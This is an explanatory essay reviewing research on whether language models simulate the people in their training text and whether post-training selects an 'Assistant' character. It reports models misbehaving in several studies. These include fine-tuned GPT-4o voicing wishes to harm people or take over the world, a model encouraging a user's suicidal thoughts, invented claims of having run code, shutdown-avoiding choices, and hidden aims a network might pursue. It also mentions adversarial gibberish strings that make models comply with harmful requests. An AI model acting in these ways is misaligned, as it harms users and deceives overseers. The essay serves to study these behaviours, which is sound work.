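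In one travel-planning conversation, the person had a private list of wishes that included outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the person and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model said it was good, then immediately asked for places with outdoor seating.

High scores on this test show that a base model matches a population in the variety of its turns, which it could do even if each speaker's personality drifted during the conversation. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes wander off topic and may lose track of a speaker's aims in long conversations. They also compared the order of conversational moves, such as asking and informing, in dialogues about travel bookings. On a scale where 0 means identical, the larger base models differed from people by about 0.18 on single moves and 0.33 on sequences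 of three. Some of this increase is expected because there are many more possible sequences than single moves.

Imitating a named individual is harder. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes an attempt to make the model Qwen 3 32B write like each of 50 bloggers. One method supplied five of the blogger's own posts, and another added posts by other people for contrast. On a measure of similarity in style, every method produced posts that were less like the target blogger's writing than two different human bloggers' posts are like each other.

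This is a poor result for anyone hoping to recreate a particular person from a few pages of text. It is weaker evidence against the mixture account of base models. The methods relied on instructions, so the model was probably post-trained, and its usual style may have overridden the blogger's. Kang and colleagues would also expect a short prompt to leave many possible people in the mixture. If a prompt gives only a few traits, they say, two runs can produce people who contradict each other without the model making a mistake. They recommend using long life stories to narrow the mixture to roughly one person.

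### Whether a good predictor has to simulate

Training scores only the probabilities a network outputs, so a network might match the mixture formula without distinguishing one writer from another. Similarly, an insurer can predict how many of its customers will crash next year without simulating any of them driving.

An essay from the research group Rethink Priorities compares a language model to someone whose job is to guess how scripts continue, many of which feature a polite chatbot. That person could get very good at guessing the chatbot's lines without thinking of themselves as the chatbot. A language model might live the part like a method actor, or it might reason about the speaker from outside. The author thinks it more likely that the model makes its predictions "in some more alien way."

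Andreas has a good reply to the first doubt, because researchers have found and changed representations of this kind. In a study he describes, Li and colleagues ran models on descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. They could identify the objects' states from a model's internal activity with up to 97 percent accuracy, even when the text only implied those states. They then edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, and the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is difficult to explain if the model had learned only which words tend to follow which.

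A network that keeps a record of a beaker is still far from simulating a chemist. Andreas himself says that the experiments have found representations of limited aspects of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks, not general representations of either. The experiments also don't show that a network uses its record the way a chemist uses hers, or that a network that predicts grief feels grief. Shanahan and colleagues can accept all of this, because they use "simulation" to mean what the whole system does when it runs, however the network works inside.

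### What people leave out of writing

Even a perfect predictor of text would perfectly model people only if the text represented them fairly. Kang and colleagues state this as an assumption. In the mixture formula, a writer's initial weight is their share of the training text, so an accountant who has posted a thousand times counts about a thousand times as much as one who has posted once, and one who never writes anything doesn't count at all.

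Context can correct for much of this. Suppose a certain kind of writer starts with a weight of one in a million. If each of seven phrases in the prompt is eight times as likely from that writer as from everyone else, together the phrases favour that writer by about two million to one, enough to make them the most likely author. But no prompt can correct for people who left no text, or for things that hardly anyone writes down. janus would answer that a model can combine what it has learned into people who never existed. This is plausible for a new mixture of familiar traits, but less so for conduct that nobody describes.

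One of the larger gaps in training text is what people do. Kang and colleagues point out that the text contains no direct record of its writers' actions, only what they said about them. People write about what they have done and what they intend to do, but they often don't carry out their intentions. If a researcher asks a simulated accountant whether she will report her manager for fraud, she is likely to state an intention. Kang and colleagues suggest moving the story forward to the following week and asking what she did. That should help, though people's accounts of their own conduct are often flattering too.

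Ignorance is also difficult to reproduce. Base models are trained on text that includes encyclopaedias and textbooks, and Kang and colleagues find that models have difficulty leaving this knowledge out when they simulate someone who lacks it. Simulated pupils make many of the typical arithmetic mistakes, but less often than real pupils do. The researchers are testing a second model that estimates whether the person being simulated would know a fact and rejects the answer if not.

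### Fiction

Much of what people write is about fictional characters. Shanahan and colleagues list novels and screenplays among the sources of a model's characters, alongside biographies and interviews, and they think the model picks up plots along with the characters. Stories about love triangles make it easy for a chatbot to play the rejected lover, and stories about computers that turn on their makers let it play one of those computers.

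Marks and colleagues give an example from a post-trained model, Claude Opus 4. They asked it what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, including a remark about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI disasters, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged the model to give it.

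Fiction in the training data can make a base model a misleading guide to real people, because fictional characters act to serve the plot. Few novels are about a bookkeeper who keeps honest accounts for thirty years, so a model that learned about bookkeepers partly from novels might overestimate how often real bookkeepers embezzle.

Proponents of the simulator view can reply that a good predictor has to learn to tell a ledger from a thriller, since confusing them would raise its loss. Andreas reports some evidence for this from Lin and colleagues, who asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 percent of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent when the prompt attributed them to a careful Professor Smith, and fewer than 20 percent when it contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions,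 so they must have changed the answers by changing what kind of writer the model was imitating.

But 42 percent of Professor Smith's answers were still wrong, even though the prompt made clear what kind of text it was. Many prompts don't. A scenario in which a bookkeeper, alone in the office at night, finds proof of a fraud could begin either a case study for accountants or a thriller. A base model that continues it as a thriller may be predicting the text quite well, but its bookkeeper will be a poor guide to what a real one would do.

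## The AI assistant as a character: the persona selection model

A base model can write both honest bookkeepers and embezzlers. A company that sells a bookkeeping assistant needs an honest one every time, and it relies on post-training to get it. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, post-training does this mostly by selecting and refining a character that the base model could already write. They call this character the Assistant and argue that its traits explain most of what users see.

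The earliest chat assistants didn't need post-training. In 2021 Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. A base model then answered the question helpfully too, because that was the most likely continuation. According to the persona selection model, post-training has much the same effect as those samples, except that it changes the network itself. It can also give the character new skills. For example, no one in the pre-training text knew the syntax that Anthropic's models use to operate software tools, so the models have to learn it in post-training.

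Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work. They cite the work on base models by Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues, as well as Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and "the void", a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Their contribution is mainly to state the idea explicitly and collect the evidence for it.

### Training as evidence about a character

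Each training example consists of a request and an answer. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. They predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character.

Suppose a network's Assistant is probably a careful coder, with a weight of 0.90, but might be a careless one (0.07) or a malicious one (0.03). A developer now trains the network on an example in which a user asks for an ordinary web form and the answer contains a security flaw that the user didn't request. The careful coder would write this answer with probability 0.01, the careless one with probability 0.2 and the malicious one with probability 0.5. (All of these numbers are invented.) The new weights come from the same rule that identified the accountant as the writer of an email:

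new weight ∝ old weight × *p*(answer | request, character)

The products are 0.009, 0.014 and 0.015, which add up to 0.038. Dividing each by this total gives the new weights.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | Weight after | Weight after if the user had asked for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Careless | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
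| Malicious | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

In the last column, the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to show a class what it looks like. Each of the three coders would write it with a probability of about 0.95, so the example provides almost no evidence about which of them is answering.

The change in weights also affects answers on other subjects. Suppose a user asks for a way to make money quickly, and the only character who would suggest a crime is the malicious coder, who does so 20 percent of the time. Training raises the chance of such a suggestion from 0.6 percent to about 8 percent, even though the training example had nothing to do with money.

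Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly. A second example would raise the malicious coder's weight to 0.72 and a third to 0.87, but networks trained on thousands of such examples still answer most questions normally. One likely reason is that the examples resemble each other, so later ones add little evidence. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that this further training, called fine-tuning, is simply updating on evidence.

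### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran a real version of this experiment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

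Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They tested each copy on the same 44 questions, which ranged from hangovers to what it would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct answers didn't. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

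*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model received earlier. Wang and colleagues have evidence that this can't fully explain the misalignment. They repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But this version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on the wrong answers may have eroded that training instead.

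They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. Emergent misalignment appeared again, even though the reward was only a number, so the model had no malicious text to copy. In its private reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". This is what we would expect on the persona reading, and it is harder to explain as erosion.

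The persona reading could also have explained the opposite result, which weakens this evidence. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If the careless coder in the example had started with a weight of 0.30 and the malicious one with 0.001, the same training would have left the malicious one below 0.01, and the network would have become careless but not malicious. Nobody had measured these starting weights, so the theory predicted that malice would increase, but not by how much.

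Marks and colleagues cite another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. An erosion of safety training wouldn't cause this, but someone who used those bird names probably lived in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states for part of it.

### Changing the prompts in training

If fine-tuning works by changing what the examples imply about the Assistant, changing only the requests and keeping the same answers should alter its effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this with the insecure code examples in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction to each example before training GPT-4.1 and removed it for testing.

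Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, as did a more specific instruction that the model's code often contains a subtle error. The models still learned to write insecure code. A placebo instruction with nearly the same wording as the specific one, but no mention of errors, didn't reduce misalignment.

Marks and colleagues argue that when a model is instructed to write bad code, doing so no longer suggests malice. They compare this to a school play, where a child who is praised for playing a bully learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to be a bully.

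Tan and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less to change. In the worked example, the network gave the unrequested flaw a total probability of 0.038, for a loss of about 3.3. When the user asks for the flaw, its probability rises to about 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. A smaller loss leads to smaller adjustments, whether or not the network represents any characters. Both accounts therefore predict that a relevant instruction will work and that a placebo won't.

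The method also works for habits that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. The instruction made the Spanish less surprising during training, which explains the result at least as well as personality does.

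Another of their results is harder to explain on the persona reading. A model they trained on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned, but training on popular tastes had no such effect. Few people would have predicted malice from a taste for recorders, although the odd answers could suggest a troll or a contrarian. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives ill intent in these answers.

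The instruction also doesn't remove the malicious character. In a result that Tan and colleagues call mysterious, telling a model "You write insecure code" after this treatment could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that prompt had never appeared in training and doesn't ask for malice.

### Features for villains and sarcasm

Researchers can also check what changes inside the network. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first network's activity into features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed some of its pre-training text, and obtained 2.1 million features.

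They found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in the misaligned copies. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o's activity, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, usually responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them behave better. Its activity separated all the aligned models the team examined from all the misaligned ones. It also rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, a share too low for the 44 questions to reveal any misalignment.

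Many of the other nine features involve sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic dialogue in fan fiction. This makes sense if fine-tuning favours any character who would give the answers in the training data, since someone who tells you never to see a doctor may be joking. Compared with models trained on subtle errors, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had more activity in one of the sarcasm features.

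The villain also seems to come largely from fiction. A real programmer who secretly sabotaged code would have good reason to be polite in conversation, whereas these models announce their plans. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of similar features in four models with publicly available weights, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning also suppressed features related to safety and to being an assistant, so the erosion account is probably partly right.

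Chen and colleagues (2025) measure traits more directly, with persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, they start from a description of a trait, collect answers that show it and answers that don't, and average the network's activity over each group. The vector is the difference:

*v* = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Adding a multiple of *v* to the network's activity while it generates text strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors change whether a prompt or fine-tuning induces the trait. This is some of the better evidence that fine-tuning resembles giving the network more information about a character.

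This is weaker evidence that the network has one coherent character, because a network could have separate controls for flattery and malice without combining them into anything like a person. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased errors. No single feature exactly predicted the behavior of any misaligned copy.

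### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among other characters. They told three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers averaged the network's activity over the answers that fitted each role, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

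The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. When the models answered as themselves, they were close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity for the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles.

Steering along this axis changed how the models described themselves. The researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, and it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering Llama and Gemma further from the Assistant made their responses mystical and theatrical.

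Models also move along the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In a separate case study, Llama drifted the same way while talking with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

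To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for how far the network's activity *h* extends along the axis *v*:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along the axis. If *v* has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2*v* to raise the position to 5. If the position is 6, nothing changes. The rule reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in tests that prompted the model to play someone willing to help with anything, without lowering the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

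This is good evidence that being the Assistant is a state a network can leave, but it doesn't show whether that state existed before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through its base model, they found nearly the same directions. But those answers already read as if a consultant or a ghost had written them, so the result may show only that the base model can tell such texts apart.

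Lu and colleagues' steering test on base models is more convincing. They took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, steered the base models along it, and had them continue the words "My job is to". The base models wrote more about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and less about religious callings. So a direction that marks the Assistant after post-training was already associated with helpful people before it. Lu and colleagues think the association with being an AI came later.

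*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) puts more weight on what post-training adds. It reports a strong asymmetry between post-trained and base models, and argues that when a post-trained model seems to recognise itself, it is recognising the Assistant. This fits the persona reading if "refining" a character can include making it the standard by which the network judges other characters. The character may also depend on the conversation's language, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). If so, a single axis measured in English would describe the character only partly.

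### Stories about good and bad AIs

The Assistant is an AI as well as a helpful professional, so on the persona reading it should also resemble the AIs in the model's training text. Some earlier evidence suggests that statements about an AI can affect how a model behaves. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although they had given it no examples of Pangolin doing so.

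*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by training four networks from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AIs in difficult situations behaving well for one network and badly for the other. The researchers then told each network that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios in which it had to choose between a good action and a bad one. The bad action always had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown.

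The table gives the percentage of the base models' choices that were bad. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added documents about bad AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents about good AIs | 9 | 6 |

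Documents about good AIs had a large effect, even in situations the documents didn't cover, so the network hadn't just memorised the right answers. Documents about bad AIs had a small effect that didn't extend to new situations, possibly because ordinary web text already describes plenty of bad AIs. But the network trained on very little text about AI still made the bad choice 31 percent of the time, so stories about AI can't be the only source of bad choices.

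All four models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training text included good AIs made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. However, the model whose training text included bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one too. Marks and colleagues cite this study as showing that descriptions of bad AIs make the finished assistant worse, but Tice and colleagues found this only when they added the documents late in pre-training. They suggest that the model trained on bad AIs may have improved because a bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned it clearly.

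The results show that a model's conduct as an assistant depends partly on the text about AIs in its training data, but not that a good character learned this way is robust. In the tests, the models chose between two written options. They were far smaller than commercial models, and their post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning that large developers now use. Tice and colleagues also found that the documents about good AIs didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment.

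### Blazers and laptops

Although developers train the Assistant to identify itself as an AI, it sometimes describes itself as a human. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and to have miscopied a number from the screen. More often, models make smaller slips, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar and referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

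A developer is unlikely to have deliberately rewarded a claim to own a blazer. Marks and colleagues think the network models the Assistant partly on people, which would explain the claim, since people who deliver things wear clothes. This is plausible, but it doesn't favour the persona reading over the cultural-technology reading, because a system that only reproduced how shopkeepers and programmers write would make the same claims. The laptop claim may also have arisen because raters preferred answers that appeared to report a check, whether or not the model had run one.

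The São Paulo economist example is more informative because the researchers changed something specific inside the network and a human biography appeared. However, Qwen usually took on a human identity, while Gemma tended to take on a non-human one. The Assistant may therefore draw on fictional machines as well as people. Marks and colleagues accept this, and note that features for chatbots and video-game characters are often active when a model talks with a user.

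### Reused concepts and new ones

Interpretability evidence suggests that post-training mostly reuses what a network learned in pre-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotional content as accurately from the activity of base models as from that of post-trained models, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. But a network could keep its old concepts and use them in a new way, so this result shows only that post-trained models have concepts from which a human-like character could be built.

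Marks and colleagues caution that concepts a network reuses from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than concepts it develops later. If so, interpretability research will find mostly reused concepts, even if the new ones matter a great deal.

The problem affects Wang and colleagues' study in particular. They trained their sparse autoencoder on pre-training text, so it was likely to find features useful for describing such text, including features for fictional villains. A kind of malice that first developed during fine-tuning would have been much easier to miss. Other researchers have compared base and post-trained models directly and found some features specific to the post-trained models. In one study these were less than 1 percent of the total, though even a small share of features could have a large effect on behaviour. Many of them concerned refusals or questions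 about the model's own emotions.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the theory predicts how easily training can make a model helpful and harmless. But it argues that the theory is an incomplete account of current and future AI behavior, and that relying on it for the safety of superintelligent systems is risky. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how complete the theory is. They expect that much more post-training could make models less like the characters in their training text, particularly if developers train them on tasks that no character in that text performed.

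They write that they hadn't noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they didn't measure this. The networks that Wang, Tan and Lu and their colleagues studied also date from 2024 and 2025. A more direct test would be to measure the Assistant Axis repeatedly while a developer trains a current model on long tasks, and check whether the model's position on it still predicts its behavior.

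## Objections to the character view: an alien mind, or no mind

On the character view, people can predict much of what a chatbot will do by asking what sort of character it is. Some critics reply that the character is only a performance by something that thinks unlike any human. Others doubt that anything behind the character thinks at all.

### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the alien-mind view in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each individual drunk in a bar will say, without getting drunk herself. Drunkenness would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would soon learn not to make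 her drunk. She stays sober even if she acts out one of her predictions.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predicting many people is a different task from being one person, so learning to do it shouldn't make a network much like a person. One objection is that a network might predict what an angry person will do by feeling a little of the anger, as people often do with an angry friend. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works for people because all human brains have the same basic structure, so one can serve as a template for another. A network starts training with nothing like a human brain, so it has to work out how anger affects people without that template. They add that predicting a complicated event well usually involves keeping track of several possibilities instead of playing one out in detail.

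Drunkenness suits this argument unusually well because it impairs nearly everything a person does, so a permanently drunk network would have a higher loss. Most traits don't impair people so broadly. A network could have a state that works like an accountant's dislike of false entries and is active only while it writes an accountant's words, and this wouldn't make it worse at predicting thieves. So the argument gives a good reason to doubt that a predictor is permanently any one of its characters, but not to doubt that it enters a different human-like state for each.

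The claim that the actress stays sober when she performs is mainly about what she feels. Suppose she takes a job as a bookkeeper and always does what she predicts an honest accountant would do. Her books will be honest whatever she feels. Her employer might still worry that she will one day have a reason to drop the part, because she has rent to pay and a life outside the job. She has those motives because she is human, and a newly trained network has had no earlier life in which to acquire any. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange preferences, which might give a network motives of its own, but that is a separate argument that the actress analogy doesn't support.

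Their point about templates is right at the start of training, but it may not be by the end. People have much in common, so the most efficient way to predict millions of them may be to build one general model of a person and adjust it for each writer. The network would then have learned its own template. Marks and colleagues report that networks use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters.

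Researchers have some early evidence on whether such a template resembles a human mind on the inside. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models develop a modular organisation like that of human cognition, even though different pressures shaped the two. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked models to judge how similar different years are. The larger models settled on a reference year and compressed the distance to other years logarithmically, as people do with many quantities. On such a scale, the gap between 10 and 20 years ago is as large as the gap between 100 and 200 years ago.

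These findings are about how models organise knowledge, and they provide little evidence about anger or loyalty. But they show that a network that starts out nothing like a human brain can still end up with some of the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that we shouldn't expect a machine to have human-like states by default, not that it could never have one.

### What might lie behind the Assistant

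Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the system would ever surprise someone who perfectly understood the Assistant's beliefs and aims. These views differ mainly on whether the network has aims apart from those of its characters.

On the "operating system" view, the network is like a program that runs a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have aims. Post-training might add something simple to the network, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but it would not give the network aims of its own.

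The opposite view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. A popular cartoon depicts the network as a shoggoth wearing a mask, which represents the Assistant. On this view, the network has its own aims, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves those aims, though it might stop in an unfamiliar situation.

The "router" view lies between them. Suppose a company rewards its bookkeeping assistant for keeping customers talking. The network might learn to switch to a chattier character whenever a customer's messages get shorter. None of the characters would want to prolong the conversation, but the whole system would behave as if it wanted to.

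A router could mislead people without any character lying. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, but the user would still be misled about what the system knows. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be simple, so developers could probably guess its "aim" from the behavior they had rewarded.

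There is good reason to expect most of a language model's aims to belong to characters. The network already has the machinery for writing people who pursue goals, and training tends to reuse what is there, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. But a network can clearly learn to pursue a goal without a character. Other networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy and no characters to draw on.

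One observation counts against the simplest version of the shoggoth view, in which the network has aims that it pursues whenever it isn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. It treated the request as part of a data file and wrote more of the file, as a base model might well do. A network with such aims would have had an opportunity to pursue them here. But a shoggoth that hid its aims carefully could have written the same file.

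### A coin flip in the user's words

Marks and colleagues ran another test that is harder to reconcile with the view that the network only predicts text. They wrote a message in which a user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks. Tails means writing a program that calculates how much poison in a city's water supply would do the most harm, one of its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the user says how the coin landed, and the network supplies the next word.

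A predictor with no stake in the outcome should treat heads and tails about equally. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Counting only these two continuations, it wrote "heads" about 99 percent of the time.

The researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones. They wrote two versions of the message for each pair, 50 in all, with the preferred task on heads in one and tails in the other, so a general tendency to write "heads" can't explain the result. The post-trained model gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcomes it preferred, while its base model typically stayed around 50 percent.

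The missing word was part of the user's text, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired those preferences. Defenders of the operating-system view can reply that post-training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

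There may be a simpler explanation, at least for the poison example. Developers train models hard against producing dangerous content, and Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a chat. A network that avoids any text likely to lead to a poisoned reservoir would write "heads" whether or not it liked dice. A test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model slightly prefers, would help separate avoidance from preference.

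Researchers could also repeat the coin test with instructions that change the model's character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes measuring the preferences of Gemma 3 27B on 500 tasks, with no persona instruction and with each of fifteen, and then choosing six personas for further tests, partly because they shifted those preferences. If the coin then favoured whatever a poet or a villain would like, the preferences would seem to belong to the character. If it still favoured the tasks the default Assistant prefers, they would seem to be a more lasting property of the network. But they would still be the Assistant's familiar preferences, which is weak evidence for a mind with alien ones.

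### Odd sums and badly written characters

Arithmetic provides better evidence that networks work differently from people. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

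The model had learned a way of adding that helped it to predict numbers, and had separately learned how people explain addition. Its behaviour was therefore like a person's even though the mechanism behind it was not. This isn't very surprising on the persona reading, because the Assistant gives the explanation a helpful person would give, whatever calculation produced the number. People can also be wrong about how they reach an answer, so the false explanation is weaker evidence of a difference from humans than the method of adding is. It does mean that asking the Assistant how it thinks is a poor way to find out how the network works.

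Models also make mistakes that few people with their abilities would make. Some that can do advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 got it right in its private reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself.

Marks and colleagues reply that a human-like character can be badly written. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not know the right temperature. Either way, the author is still writing a character. It would be different if the author had chosen the digits to send readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think that most odd errors resemble the author's ignorance, and that only something like the coded message would count against their theory.

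Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find nonsense strings of words and symbols that make models comply with harmful requests. No one would expect a person to become more willing to help with a crime after reading gibberish. Marks and colleagues compare the effect to getting a story's author drunk, which would change what the characters do without being evidence of what they are like.

This reply is plausible for "strawberry", because there is an independent reason for the error: networks receive text as tokens and rarely deal with single letters. The explanation for 3 + 5 is weaker. After seeing the answer, Marks and colleagues guessed that the network represented the Assistant both as someone who says no to such questions and as someone who knows arithmetic. Their explanation would be more convincing if someone predicted that removing the bias towards "no" would remove the contradiction,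 and then found that it did.

Without predictions like that, a defender could explain away any unhuman behaviour as bad writing. But errors that come from a lack of ability should become rarer as models improve, and they shouldn't consistently serve a purpose. Suppose a bookkeeping model makes small errors that always send money to the same supplier, whether its instructions make it a cheerful bookkeeper or a stern one, but adds perfectly whenever that supplier isn't involved. Bad writing would be a poor explanation, and researchers would have to look for an aim that didn't belong to either character.

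The alien-mind reading needs a test of this kind just as much. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a company trained an AI only on humanity's kindest words, the result might make them cry, but "it wouldn't be real". If so, no amount of kind behaviour could count against their view. They would need to say what researchers should expect to find inside the network if that view were wrong.

### A liking for cats, passed on in numbers

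In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an even stranger difference between models and people. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which its own experiments also use. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says that it loves cats.

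A person could copy ten thousand such lists of numbers without becoming fonder of cats. The result also seems hard to explain on the persona reading, in which we ask what sort of character would give each answer in the training data, because no human reader could say what sort of person would write 845, 778, 982.

But the network might be able to. Suppose a quirk in how this network stores words and digits means that the instruction about cats makes certain numbers 10 percent more likely (an invented figure). A sequence of a hundred such numbers would then be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely to be written by a cat lover as by an ordinary writer. On this account, the numbers are evidence about a character, but only for a network with the same quirks. That would fit Cloud and colleagues' finding that the trait passed between models only when they shared a base model.

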